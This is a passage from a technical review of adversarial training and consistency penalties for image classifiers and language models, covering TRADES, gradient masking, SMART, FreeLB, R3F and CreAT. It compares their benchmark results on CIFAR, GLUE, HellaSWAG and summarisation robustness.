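Engstrom and colleagues' plots of the loss around test images fit this account. Logit pairing sometimes made the loss surface bumpier, with lower loss close to the image, and attacks needed more steps to succeed. But a bumpy surface does not prove that a model is weak. One of Mosbach and colleagues' MNIST models, trained with a clean loss and the pairing term, had a local peak in the loss at the input itself, yet it kept 88.9% accuracy under their strongest attack.

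Adversarial training can also produce false robustness without a consistency term. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) studies fast adversarial training, which uses a one-step attack. In this setting, accuracy against the one-step attack can suddenly rise above clean accuracy while accuracy against multi-step attacks collapses to nearly zero. One model trained on perturbations of size 8/255 resisted perturbations of 6/255 in the attack's direction but failed at 2/255. It had learned to handle the points the attack reached but not the region around them.

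### TRADES: splitting robust error in two

In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) took a different route to a consistency term in their method, TRADES, starting from the kinds of mistake a classifier can make. They analyse two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and a model that gives each input a score f(x) and predicts the sign of that score.

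The natural error is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong without any perturbation. The robust error is the share for which some perturbation within the budget, including none at all, gives a wrong answer. The boundary error is the share that the model gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, where the prediction switches. An input that counts towards the robust error is either wrong already or right but close enough to the boundary to flip. It cannot be both, so

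robust error = natural error + boundary error

A model classifies ten numbers by their sign, and an adversary can move each number by up to 1. Five of the numbers have the label +1 (3, 2, 1.5, 0.5 and −2), and five have the label −1 (−3, −2.5, −1.2, −0.3 and 0.7). The model gets −2 and 0.7 wrong, so the natural error is 0.2. It gets 0.5 and −0.3 right, but the adversary can move either one across zero, so the boundary error is also 0.2. The robust error is the sum of the two, 0.4.

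Reducing one part can increase the other. Zhang and colleagues describe inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, with labels that alternate in stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes has no natural error, but every input lies within ε of a boundary, so its robust error is 1. A classifier that always predicts "positive" is wrong half the time, but no perturbation can change its prediction, so its robust error is 1/2.

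The natural error already has a standard stand-in, the clean loss. Zhang and colleagues' contribution was a stand-in for the boundary error. If an input lies within ε of the boundary, some x′ within the budget has a score of the opposite sign (or zero), so the product f(x)·f(x′) is zero or negative. This condition compares the model's two outputs and does not involve the label. To turn it into something that training can minimise, they replace the yes-or-no count with a function φ that is at least 1 whenever the product is zero or negative and never falls below 0:

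boundary error ≤ average of ( maximum over x′ within ε of φ( f(x)·f(x′) / λ ) )

One such function is the hinge, φ(a) = max(1 − a, 0). With λ = 1, scores of 0.5 and −0.2 have a product of −0.1 and a hinge value of 1.1, which is above the 1 counted for a flipped prediction. Scores of 0.5 and 0.4 have a product of 0.2 and a hinge value of 0.8 even though the prediction hasn't flipped, so the bound overcounts. With λ = 0.1, the hinge values become 2 and 0. A smaller λ penalises flips more heavily and leaves more small, harmless changes unpenalised.

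The theorem gives a justification for penalizing differences between clean and perturbed outputs, which logit pairing lacked. But it covers only two classes, and its extension to more is a heuristic. It also concerns the true maximum over x′, whereas training uses the best x′ found in a few gradient steps. If those steps fail to find the model's weak points, the computed penalty can be small while the boundary error is large.

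For many classes, with p(x) for the model's output probabilities and β for 1/λ, the usual form of the objective is

minimise the average of [ L_clean + β · maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) ) ]

β is usually 6. In terms of the three-part template, the clean loss has a weight of 1, the adversarial loss 0 and the consistency term 6. The attack also differs from the one in logit pairing, because it maximises the divergence itself and not the loss on the label. The divergence is zero at the clean input, and so is its gradient, so the attack starts from a tiny random displacement. As β grows without limit, the solution to the striped example tends towards the classifier that always gives the same answer.

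On CIFAR-10, β had the effect the theory predicts. In a small network, raising it from 0.1 to 1 increased accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 26.5% to 44.7% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 87.0%. Raising it from 1 to 5 increased accuracy under attack by only another 6.0 points and lowered clean accuracy by another 5.3. In a larger network, β = 6 gave 84.9% clean accuracy and 56.6% accuracy under attack, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. On MNIST, raising β barely changed clean accuracy.

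These gains held up under much harder testing. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that counts an input as broken if any of them succeeds. Of 49 published models, 13 lost more than 10 points of their claimed robust accuracy, and eight lost more than 30. The robust accuracy of the published TRADES model with β = 6 fell from 56.4% to 53.1%, and that of the model of Mądry and colleagues fell from 47.0% to 44.0%, so TRADES kept its lead of about nine points.

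### When TRADES overestimates its own robustness

TRADES is less dependable at other settings. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained the same network several times on CIFAR-100 with β = 3, a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 0.1, changing only the random seed. In a normal run, accuracy was 24.4% under ten-step PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack. In another run, it was 28.7% under PGD and 10.4% under AutoAttack. The second model scored higher on PGD, the usual test, but was actually about half as robust.

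Most of the extra damage came from Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that uses no gradients. Li and colleagues called a run unstable if its accuracy under PGD was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack. They then trained ten models at each of several settings and counted the unstable ones:

| Weight β | Batch 128, rate 0.1 | Batch 256, rate 0.1 | Batch 512, rate 0.1 | Batch 128, rate 0.05 | Batch 128, rate 0.01 |
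|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Smaller weights, smaller batches and larger learning rates all made the problem more likely. Having more classes seemed to as well, since on CIFAR-10 only one run in six was unstable at β = 1 and none at β = 3. The usual weight of 6 is therefore fairly safe, which fits Croce and Hein's result. Lowering the learning rate during training did not prevent instability at β = 1. All three runs were unstable, and their accuracy averaged 28.8% under PGD and 4.8% under AutoAttack.

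A weaker consistency term causes more masking, possibly because a model trained with a small β gives up little clean accuracy to flatten its outputs across the whole budget. Distorting the surface near the training perturbations would then be the easier way to reduce the penalty.

Measurements during training suggest that the consistency term caused the instability. In the epoch when one run became unstable, the gradient of the KL term spiked in several batches, while the gradient of the clean loss stayed fairly steady. In some epochs the model classified the perturbed training images more accurately than the clean ones, so the attack was helping the model. Some runs later recovered without intervention, after a single large training step.

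Li and colleagues based a remedy on this recovery. After each epoch, they estimated how much further the loss could rise within the budget from the point where the attack had stopped. A large value means the attack has not settled on a peak. When the value passed a threshold, they added random noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch, which forced a large correction. They also did not save models from epochs with a high value, because the common practice of choosing the model with the best PGD accuracy tends to select masked models. With both changes, accuracy under AutoAttack returned to 20.0%, about the same as in normal runs.

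### Attacking without the model's gradients

An attacker who can see a model's gradients has more information than one who can see only its outputs, so a gradient attack should do at least as well as one without gradients. When it does worse, the gradients are a poor guide to the attack, which is called gradient masking. Square Attack doesn't use gradients. It proposes random changes to the input and keeps those that make the output worse. The published TRADES model had 59.4% accuracy under Square Attack and 53.1% under the best gradient attack, so there was no sign of masking. In Li and colleagues' unstable run, accuracy was 12.2% under Square Attack and 28.7% under PGD, a gradient attack, which is a sign of masking.

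Athalye and colleagues list other warning signs: a one-step attack beats an attack with many steps, random sampling finds harmful inputs that a gradient attack misses, a larger budget does not make an attack more successful, or an unlimited budget does not let it succeed every time.

Gradient attacks can also fail for purely numerical reasons. If a model gives the right class a probability of almost exactly 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Multiplying every logit by 1,000 has this effect without changing any prediction. Croce and Hein found that one published defence had 79.7% accuracy under a gradient attack on cross-entropy but 40.2% under all four attacks in AutoAttack. AutoAttack therefore includes a gradient attack on a loss that does not change when the logits are rescaled.

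Any consistency term thus needs testing with at least one attack that does not use the model's gradients, alongside gradient attacks with many steps, several step sizes and many restarts. An attack that estimates the gradient from the model's outputs is not enough. Mosbach and colleagues tried one such attack, SPSA, on the MNIST logit-squeezing model, and accuracy was 54.1%, compared with 5.0% under PGD with restarts. The bumps that trap a gradient attack can also trap an attack that estimates the gradient.

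For language models trained on embedding perturbations, hostile prompts written by people or other models can serve the same purpose as Square Attack, because they don't use the defended model's gradients. They are also the attacks users will actually send.

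## SMART: penalising output change when fine-tuning BERT-type models

Researchers working on text classifiers used the consistency penalty mostly to improve accuracy on ordinary text, with the attack serving as a way to find useful training examples. Much of this work dates from 2015 to 2022 and uses models with at most a few hundred million parameters. Newer models have long since overtaken its benchmark scores, but its comparisons between methods are still evidence on whether a consistency term helps.

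### Virtual adversarial training

An ordinary adversarial attack requires the correct label because it raises the loss on that label. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015) removed this requirement in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*. Their method searches for the perturbation within the budget that most changes the model's own prediction, as TRADES later did with images, and adds the resulting KL divergence to the clean loss during training. In a longer paper, *Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) explain that the perturbations are only "virtually" adversarial because no label defines them. The penalty can therefore be applied to unlabelled text, which is plentiful.

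Like the attack in TRADES, the search starts from a tiny random vector, d, but it computes only one gradient, so it takes very little computation. A classifier with two labels shows why one gradient can be enough. Its output depends on a single score, s, the logarithm of the odds of one label over the other, and for small perturbations the divergence is proportional to the square of the change in s. The worst small perturbation lies along the gradient of s, and the gradient of the divergence at e + d lies along the same line, whatever d was. With two labels and a small budget, the virtual attack and the ordinary attack can therefore differ only in sign. With K labels there can be K − 1 sensitive directions, and one gradient gives a mixture of them that favours the most sensitive.

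Miyato and colleagues tested both losses on IMDB film reviews in their text-classification paper, using a recurrent network, a type of model that preceded transformers. The error rate was 7.39% with neither loss, 6.21% with the adversarial loss and 5.91% with the virtual one, but the virtual loss could also use 50,000 unlabelled reviews. On DBpedia, a set of Wikipedia pages with no unlabelled data, the error rates were 0.90%, 0.79% and 0.76% in the same order, so the two losses performed almost equally well.

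On short snippets from Rotten Tomatoes, the virtual adversarial loss, which doesn't depend on labels, raised the error rate from 17.9% to 19.1%. Training used about 9,600 labelled snippets and 7.9 million unlabelled reviews, and Miyato and colleagues suspected that the penalty on the unlabelled text had overwhelmed the ordinary loss, making the model's predictions more stable but less accurate. Adding the adversarial loss, which does depend on labels, lowered the error rate to 16.6%.

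### SMART step by step

SMART applies the same kind of penalty while fine-tuning a pretrained transformer, that is, while training a general model further on one task. Jiang and colleagues were worried about overfitting, because a model with hundreds of millions of parameters can easily memorise a few thousand examples. Each update goes as follows:

1. Add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to every number in the embeddings.
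2. Compute the symmetrised KL divergence between the outputs for the clean and the noisy embeddings, and its gradient with respect to the noisy ones. Rescale the gradient so that its largest entry is 0.001, and add it to the noisy embeddings.
3. Move any number that is now more than 0.00001 from its clean value back to that limit.
4. Update the parameters to reduce the clean loss, plus λ times the divergence at the point just found, plus a proximal term.

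The step in (2) is up to 100 times the budget, so the clipping in (3) leaves almost every coordinate at the limit, and the result is close to a one-step sign attack. The small budget applies to each number separately, so for 100 tokens with 768 numbers each, it allows a perturbation with an L2 length of about 0.003.

The weight λ was 1, 3 or 5, depending on the task.

The proximal term, which has a weight of 1, is the symmetrised KL divergence between the current model's outputs and those of a running average of its earlier versions on the same clean inputs. It is separate from the consistency penalty, which compares one model's outputs on two different inputs. The proximal term restrains parameter drift indirectly, by penalising updates that change many predictions at once.

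### How much of the gain comes from the penalty

Jiang and colleagues tested SMART mainly on GLUE, a collection of English tasks. The model judges whether one sentence follows from another in MNLI and RTE, whether a passage answers a question in QNLI, whether a film review is positive or negative in SST-2, and whether two sentences are paraphrases in MRPC. Jiang and colleagues also tested a BERT model with 110 million parameters, removing each part of SMART in turn. The scores are percentages.

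| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | SMART | Without the penalty | Without the proximal term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.5 | 85.6 | 84.8 | 85.4 |
| QNLI | 91.1 | 91.7 | 91.3 | 91.6 |
| SST-2 | 92.9 | 93.0 | 92.8 | 92.9 |
| MRPC | 89.0 | 91.3 | 90.8 | 91.2 |
| RTE | 63.5 | 71.2 | 70.8 | 71.2 |

Removing the penalty lowered scores by 0.2 to 0.8 points, and removing the proximal term lowered them by at most 0.2. On the small tasks the two parts look more like substitutes, although Jiang and colleagues concluded that they complement each other. On RTE, which has about 2,500 training examples, SMART gained 7.7 points, and 7.3 of them remained without the penalty. The 0.4-point difference is about one question in a development set of 277.

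The best evidence for the penalty comes from MNLI, which has 393,000 training examples. The penalty accounted for 0.8 of the 1.1 points gained there, and the proximal term alone accounted for only 0.3. The claim that the penalty improves accuracy therefore rests on differences of less than a point.

SMART also improved accuracy on ANLI, a set of inference questions that people wrote to fool earlier models. When Jiang and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large, a stronger relative of BERT, on several inference datasets together, SMART raised its test accuracy from 49.7% to 57.1%. They did not test SMART without the penalty in this experiment, so the penalty's share of the gain is unknown.

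### FreeLB: the adversarial loss without a penalty

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, pursued the same aim with the adversarial loss alone. Standard PGD training takes K attack steps, each needing a pass forward and backward through the model, and then trains only on the final perturbation. But each backward pass can also produce a gradient for the parameters at almost no extra cost. FreeLB keeps these gradients, averages them over the K steps, and updates the parameters once:

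L = average over the K steps of ℓ(θ, e + δ(t), y)

This resembles training on a batch K times as large, with a differently perturbed copy of each example at every step. The loss has no separate term for the clean input, although the first perturbation is only random noise.

On RoBERTa-large, SMART's published scores beat FreeLB's on six of eight GLUE tasks, by less than a point everywhere except RTE, where the lead was 3.9 points. This comparison mixes several differences. SMART also has the proximal term, and FreeLB's figures are medians of five runs. (Wu and colleagues later compared both with their own method, CreAT.)

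The FreeLB results are more direct evidence on whether adversarial training needs a consistency penalty to make a model stable. Zhu and colleagues ran a 2,000-step attack on development examples that every model had classified correctly, and measured how far the loss could rise within a small distance of each. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, FreeLB cut the median rise by about 41% on RTE, 65% on MRPC and 77% on CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical. Attacks from 100 random starting points reached almost the same maximum, which makes gradient masking unlikely.

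Plain PGD training was less dependable, and on CoLA its median rise in loss was 21 times that of ordinary fine-tuning. The adversarial loss alone can flatten the loss around an input, but these measurements do not cover the hidden states.

### The two losses under one recipe

The 2022 study by Altinisik and colleagues better isolates the choice between the two losses. They fine-tuned BERT on film reviews from IMDB and from a smaller set called MR, keeping the clean loss and adding either the adversarial loss or the consistency penalty, each with a weight of 1. Both versions used three PGD steps and an L2 limit of 0.003, and were tested against four attacks that replace words in the text. All figures are percentages, and a lower attack success rate is better.

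| Measure | BERT | With adversarial loss | With consistency penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, IMDB | 63.8 | 66.2 | 71.4 |
| Attack success, MR | 62.0 | 60.5 | 61.5 |
| Accuracy, IMDB | 93.5 | 93.8 | 93.2 |
| Accuracy, MR | 85.3 | 86.6 | 86.5 |
| Accuracy on Yelp, trained on IMDB | 91.2 | 92.1 | 92.1 |
| Accuracy on Yelp, trained on MR | 87.1 | 88.2 | 81.8 |

The adversarial loss was at least as good on every measure. The penalty did particularly badly when a model trained on MR classified Yelp reviews, losing more than five points. Altinisik and colleagues blame noisy labels, since many reviews are neither wholly positive nor wholly negative. Jiang and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, as SMART's gains on MNLI were largest on the sentence pairs that human annotators disagreed about. Using a single weight may also have disadvantaged the penalty, since SMART used weights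 of up to 5.

Neither loss protected the models much against changes to the text, so robustness to small embedding perturbations did not carry over to adversarial text in this setting. On IMDB, both losses made the attacks more successful on average. Training on text with substituted words cut the attacks' success rate to between 49% and 60%, and training on reviews translated into another language and back cut it to 42%.

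### Does random noise do as well?

Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, questioned the attack itself. Their method, R3F, keeps SMART's clean loss and KL penalty but drops the proximal term and replaces the search with random noise. Each number in the noise has a scale of 0.00001, and λ ranges from 0.1 to 5 on GLUE. By their count, an R3F update costs a third more than ordinary fine-tuning, while SMART or FreeLB with one attack step costs twice as much. The scores for RoBERTa-large were nonetheless close. (QQP asks whether two questions mean the same.)

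| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | FreeLB | SMART | R3F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 90.2 | 90.6 | 91.1 | 91.1 |
| QQP | 92.2 | 92.6 | 92.4 | 92.4 |
| RTE | 86.6 | 88.1 | 92.0 | 88.5 |
| CoLA | 68.0 | 71.1 | 70.6 | 71.2 |
| SST-2 | 96.4 | 96.8 | 96.9 | 97.0 |

RTE is the exception, and the comparison favours R3F because its figures are the best of ten runs while FreeLB's are medians. Even so, if noise does as well as an attack, finding the worst-case perturbation seems to matter little for accuracy.

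It is not obvious why noise as small as R3F's should have any effect. Suppose a two-label classifier reads 100 tokens, and the gradient of its score s has a length of 100, spread fairly evenly over the 76,800 numbers in the embeddings. R3F's noise typically changes s by about 0.001, while SMART's perturbation, with the same limit on each number, changes it by about 0.2. The divergence grows with the square of this change, so SMART's penalty is roughly 50,000 times as large, and a λ of 5 cannot make up the difference.

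Dropout may better explain R3F's results. It sets a random tenth of the numbers inside the model to zero on each pass, so two passes over the same input give different outputs unless the code reuses the same random choices. R3F's penalty may therefore have mostly measured sensitivity to dropout. Zhu and colleagues found that dropout also affected FreeLB, whose RTE score rose from 87.1 to 88.1 when they reused the same choices at every attack step.

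In control experiments with larger perturbations, the attack works better than random changes. On IMDB, Miyato and colleagues replaced the virtual perturbation with random noise and kept the penalty and the unlabelled reviews. The error rate was 6.78%, so noise gave about two fifths of the attack's improvement. Park, Kim and Kang (2021) ran a similar test with real words in *Consistency Training with Virtual Adversarial Discrete Perturbation*. Their method changes a quarter of the tokens in a text. A language model proposes ten plausible substitutes for each, and the method uses the gradient to pick the one predicted to change the classifier's output most.

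With ten labelled examples per class, this gave 86.2% accuracy on news topics, compared with 83.8% for a random choice among the same ten words. With 2,500 per class, the gap shrank to half a point (92.3% against 91.8%). On ANLI, Park and colleagues' method, which has no proximal term, beat SMART's test accuracy by one point when both were trained on ANLI alone.

Most of these tests measure accuracy on clean text, where noise compares best with the attack, but the argument for a consistency term is about what happens when the input changes. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, trained models to summarise articles with R3F and with SMART, then added typing errors, synonyms or paraphrases to the articles. They measured the relative fall in ROUGE-L, which scores a summary's overlap with a reference summary. For BART, a small summarisation model,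 the average fall on CNN and Daily Mail news was 8.1% with R3F and 0.6% with SMART. For the much larger Mistral-7B on biomedical articles, the falls were nearly the same, at 13.0% and 12.4%. The attack therefore seems to make some models more robust than noise does, even where the two give similar accuracy on clean text.

Aghajanyan and colleagues also argue that ordinary fine-tuning discards general information from the pretrained model's hidden states, which they call representational collapse, and that the penalty reduces this loss. To measure it, they fine-tuned RoBERTa on SST-2, froze it, and trained a single linear layer on its representations for each of six other tasks. R3F or a variant of it scored highest on every task, ahead of both SMART and ordinary fine-tuning. A penalty on outputs can evidently affect what the hidden states retain, but these tests do not measure whether the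 clean and perturbed hidden states are closer together.

### From class labels to generated text

A classifier gives one set of probabilities per input, but a model that writes text gives one for every token. *Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues, 2025) adapts the random-noise approach to text generation with a method called NoiseFiT, which adds noise to the hidden states of selected layers instead of the embeddings. For each layer, NoiseFiT divides the average size of the clean activations by the average change that noise causes there, then selects the layers with the highest or lowest ratios.

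The loss has three terms. The ordinary loss on the clean pass has a weight of 0.5, as does a KL term that pulls the noisy output towards a softened version of the clean output. A KL term between two separate noisy passes has a weight of 0.1. Khadangi and colleagues call only the last term "consistency", but the second also compares clean and perturbed outputs. If both count as consistency penalties, their combined weight is 0.6, which is more than that of the clean loss.

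Mistral-7B was fine-tuned with 20 combinations of layers and noise levels, and each was compared with fine-tuning on the clean loss alone. Of the 20, 17 did better on MUSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, but only three did better on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, where the largest gain was 0.27 points. On a set of 208 simple questions, noise often reduced the rate of false answers, as judged by another language model, though not in every category. These comparisons change the noise and both KL terms together, so they do not show what either term contributes.

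Li and colleagues, who ran the summarisation tests, object to penalties computed over a whole output. If one token in a 60-token summary shifts by 3 nats and the others don't change, the average divergence is 0.05 nats, the same as if every token had shifted by 0.05 nats. But that one token may be the name of a drug or the word "not", where an error could change the summary's meaning.

Their alternative, S²R², splits the summary into segments at punctuation marks and averages the hidden states within each. It then pairs the clean and perturbed segments and scores each segment's drift by cosine distance. The penalty is the average drift plus a smooth approximation to the largest drift:

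L_sem = average of d(u) + (1/β) · ln( sum over segments u of exp(β · d(u)) )

If nine of ten segments drift by 0.02 and one drifts by 0.8, the average is 0.098, the same as if all ten had drifted by 0.098. But with β = 10, the second term is 0.80 in the first case and 0.33 in the second, so training concentrates on the segment that drifted most. During training, both passes read the same reference summary, so the penalty compares hidden states for identical words, which makes it a form of representation matching. Another term keeps the fine-tuning updates small.

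S²R² did not clearly beat SMART. With BART on news, paraphrasing the article lowered S²R²'s ROUGE-L by 0.6% and SMART's by 1.8%, but the meaning of S²R²'s summaries drifted slightly more on average, according to an automatic similarity score. With T5, another small model, on biomedical articles, the meaning drifted far less with S²R² than with SMART, but typing errors lowered S²R²'s ROUGE-L by 32%, compared with 5% for SMART. With Mistral-7B, S²R²'s ROUGE-L fell less than SMART's, but its summaries drifted more in meaning. ROUGE-L and the similarity score are computed over the whole summary, so, like a whole-output penalty, they could miss a changed name or a reversed conclusion. The experiments therefore leave the central claim largely untested.

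## CreAT: whether a perturbation that changes the output also moves the representation

The benchmark results for SMART, FreeLB and R3F mostly concern outputs. Wu and colleagues recorded both the loss and the change in BERT's hidden states during the same training runs, so their paper is the most direct test of whether a perturbation that changes a model's output also moves its representation. The attack did both on two of their four tasks. On the other two, it raised the loss but moved the representation little more than random noise did.

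### Loss and similarity on four tasks

Wu and colleagues divide a BERT-type model into an encoder, the pretrained stack of transformer layers, and a small classifier on top that starts from random weights for each new task. They treat the encoder's final output, one vector per token, as the representation.

They fine-tuned BERT on SST-2 and MNLI from GLUE, DREAM (multiple-choice questions about a conversation), and HellaSWAG (choosing the most plausible of four endings to a short passage). At each training step, they recorded the loss on the perturbed input and the lowest cosine similarity between the clean and perturbed representations of any token in the sentence. They averaged both measures over the first 20% of steps, since the model becomes more robust later in training, and repeated the measurements with random perturbations as a control.

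The standard attack produced the highest loss on every task. Its effects on the representation and on accuracy varied:

| Task | Shift in representation, compared with random noise | Change in accuracy from adversarial training (points) |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | much larger | +1.2 |
| MNLI | much larger | +0.9 |
| DREAM | slightly larger | +0.8 |
| HellaSWAG | about the same | −3.4 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that adversarial training helps BERT-type models only when it makes the encoder's representations robust, which it cannot do if the attack barely disturbs them. The first half of the evidence, that some attacks barely disturb the representations, is fairly strong. If even the lowest similarity in a sentence is high, no token's representation has turned far, so the attacks on HellaSWAG and DREAM raised the loss with little effect on the encoder.

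The link to accuracy is less certain. DREAM gained almost as much as MNLI, although its scores vary more from run to run. HellaSWAG accuracy fell from 39.4% to 36.0%, but this may depend on the attack's step size. FreeLB scored 36.6% on HellaSWAG with a step size of 0.1 and 39.8% with 0.001, a difference nearly as large as the fall. The tasks also differ in ways unrelated to the encoder. HellaSWAG is much harder for BERT, whose 39.4% is not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

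### How an attack can fool the classifier alone

The classifier usually takes one hidden state as input and is sensitive to only a few directions in it. Suppose the hidden state is 768-dimensional with norm 15, and the log-odds of the right label are its dot product with a vector w of norm 2. If the log-odds are 1.1, the right label has a probability of 0.75. An attack that shifts the hidden state by 0.75 directly against w lowers the log-odds by 1.5, to −0.4, and the probability to 0.40. The loss rises from 0.29 to 0.91, but the cosine similarity between the old and new hidden states is still about 0.999.

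A random shift of the same length gives about the same similarity, but only about 1/28 of the shift lies along w, so it changes the log-odds by about 0.05. The same pattern appears on HellaSWAG, where the attack and the noise moved the representation equally but had very different effects on the loss. It also fits the earlier Jacobian account, because the gradient that guides the attack reaches the encoder only through the directions the classifier uses.

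Training on such a perturbation can reduce the loss without changing the encoder much, because the classifier can rely less on w and more on other directions. Wu and colleagues think this happened on the harder tasks, leaving a robust classifier on top of an encoder that had barely improved. They did not test the encoder and classifier separately, so this is an interpretation.

### Adding the representation to the attack

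Their method, CreAT (short for Contextualized representation-Adversarial Training), changes what the attack looks for. Within the budget, it searches for the δ that maximises

ℓ(θ, e + δ, y) − τ · S( h(e), h(e + δ) )

Here h is the encoder's output, S is cosine similarity and τ sets how strongly the attack targets the encoder. With τ = 0, this is the standard attack. With τ = 1, a perturbation that raises the loss to 0.91 and leaves the similarity at 0.999 scores −0.09, while one that raises the loss only to 0.70 but lowers the similarity to 0.6 scores 0.10. CreAT would choose the second, which moves the representation more.

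The similarity is highest at δ = 0, where its gradient is zero, so this term can guide the search only from a nonzero starting point. In most of the fine-tuning experiments, the search took a single step of 0.1, equal to the whole budget.

The training loss is simpler:

L = ½ · ℓ(θ, e, y) + ½ · ℓ(θ, e + δ, y)

In the three-part template, CreAT gives the clean and adversarial losses a weight of one half each and the consistency term a weight of zero. It uses the similarity only during the attack, to push the two representations apart. The training step rewards the right answer on both inputs but does not directly reward bringing the representations back together.

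Wu and colleagues compared CreAT with other methods on seven tasks, three of which have not been described yet. In WNUT, the model finds names in social media posts. In AlphaNLI, it chooses the better explanation of a situation, and in RACE, it answers reading-comprehension questions from English exams. The scores are percentages, and the average covers the five tasks from WNUT onwards.

| Task | BERT | FreeLB | SMART | Standard adversarial training | CreAT |
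|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.3 | 85.5 | 85.6 | 85.2 | 85.3 |
| QQP | 71.6 | 73.1 | 72.7 | 72.9 | 73.0 |
| WNUT | 48.6 | 48.2 | 48.8 | 49.7 | 49.9 |
| DREAM | 63.0 | 64.1 | 64.5 | 63.8 | 66.0 |
| HellaSWAG | 39.4 | 39.8 | 39.2 | 36.0 | 40.5 |
| AlphaNLI | 65.2 | 65.3 | 65.1 | 64.9 | 67.0 |
| RACE | 65.3 | 62.8 | 63.3 | 63.0 | 68.0 |
| Average | 56.3 | 56.0 | 56.2 | 55.5 | 58.3 |

(The paper prints an average of 56.4 for FreeLB, but its five scores average 56.0.)

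All four methods gained about a point on MNLI and QQP. CreAT's advantage came from the other tasks, especially RACE, where it scored 2.7 points above BERT while the other three methods scored at least two points below BERT. On HellaSWAG, the task with the clearest mismatch between loss and representation, CreAT beat FreeLB by only 0.7 points.

### Which part of the attack matters

Wu and colleagues also tried each part of the attack alone, keeping the same half-and-half training loss:

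| What the perturbation does | MNLI | DREAM | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 84.3 | 63.0 | 65.2 |
| Random noise | 84.1 | 63.6 | 64.9 |
| Raises the loss | 85.2 | 64.0 | 64.9 |
| Moves the representation | 83.5 | 65.0 | 65.7 |
| Does both (CreAT) | 85.3 | 66.4 | 67.1 |

On DREAM and AlphaNLI, moving the representation helped more than raising the loss, and doing both helped most. On MNLI, moving the representation alone made BERT worse than ordinary fine-tuning. A large shift in the representation is therefore not enough to make a perturbation useful. This weakens the claim that all the benefit of adversarial training comes from robust representations. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the MNLI result but do not explain it.

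In BERT's 12-layer encoder, the two attacks changed the hidden states by similar amounts in the lower layers, and CreAT changed them more only in layers 10 to 12. CreAT also disturbed the attention weights more.

Another experiment isolates the encoder better than fine-tuning does. Wu and colleagues continued BERT's pretraining, in which the model fills in hidden words, for 100,000 more steps with or without perturbations. They then discarded the part that predicts the hidden words and fine-tuned the encoder as usual, so any benefit had to come from the encoder. HellaSWAG scores were 42.6% with ordinary pretraining, 43.1% with the standard attack and 43.8% with CreAT. On two sets of scrambled sentence pairs, the standard attack gained 0.8 points and CreAT gained 1.7 and 1.1. The standard attack therefore also improves the encoder, but by less than CreAT.

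CreAT pretraining also improved average scores on AdvGLUE, a version of GLUE with inputs altered to mislead models. BERT averaged 36.4% after ordinary extra pretraining, 37.6% after fine-tuning with FreeLB and no extra pretraining, and 39.1% after CreAT pretraining. With DeBERTa, a stronger model of the same type, CreAT pretraining raised the average from 59.1% to 61.1%, but the score on one task, RTE, fell from 78.9% to 72.0%. These gains are modest, but they are a better result than Altinisik and colleagues found for embedding perturbations against word substitutions.

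### What CreAT implies for a consistency penalty

CreAT's results support the view that changes to the representation matter. They do not show that a training objective should penalise the distance between clean and perturbed representations, because CreAT improved on the alternatives without such a penalty, and Wu and colleagues did not try adding one. They also did not report that distance at the end of training, so it is unclear whether the ordinary losses had already brought the representations close together.

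Their measurements raise a practical difficulty for the penalty. In the example with w, the attack changed the answer, but the cosine distance between the clean and perturbed hidden states is only 0.001, so a penalty on that distance would give the model almost nothing to learn from. On tasks like HellaSWAG, representation matching would probably need an attack like CreAT's to produce a distance large enough to penalise usefully. On SST-2 and MNLI the standard attack already produces one, but adversarial training already helps there without a penalty.

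SMART, the only method in the main comparison with a penalty on outputs, averaged slightly below ordinary BERT. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), which describes a competition entry for judging the logic of arguments, reports a much smaller comparison. One version of the system used FreeLB and a squared-error term, and another replaced both with a KL consistency term. Both versions scored 57.53, and the team kept the KL term because it took less computation.

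*SemRoDe* (2024), a paper on defending models against word substitutions, favours an explicit penalty. In its experiments, adding embedding perturbations to ordinary adversarial training gave only a minor improvement. The paper hypothesises that clean and adversarial examples form two separate groups in the model's feature space and that ordinary adversarial training does not bring them together, so the objective needs a term for the distance between them. The argument for a consistency term makes the same inference.

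A more recent method uses CreAT's structure for a different purpose. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* trains the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on six tasks in sequence and tries to stop it forgetting the earlier ones. One module searches for the perturbation that moves the hidden state towards the previous task's average hidden state, then trains the model to answer correctly under that perturbation. Used alone, it raised the average final score only from 55.2 to 55.4, but it cut forgetting (the average drop from a task's best score) from 3.4 points to 2.2. A standard attack on the loss gave a higher average score (55.9) but more forgetting (2.7). These differences are small for a test set of 200 examples per task. Like Wu and colleagues' results, they suggest that the target of the attack affects what the model gains from training on it.

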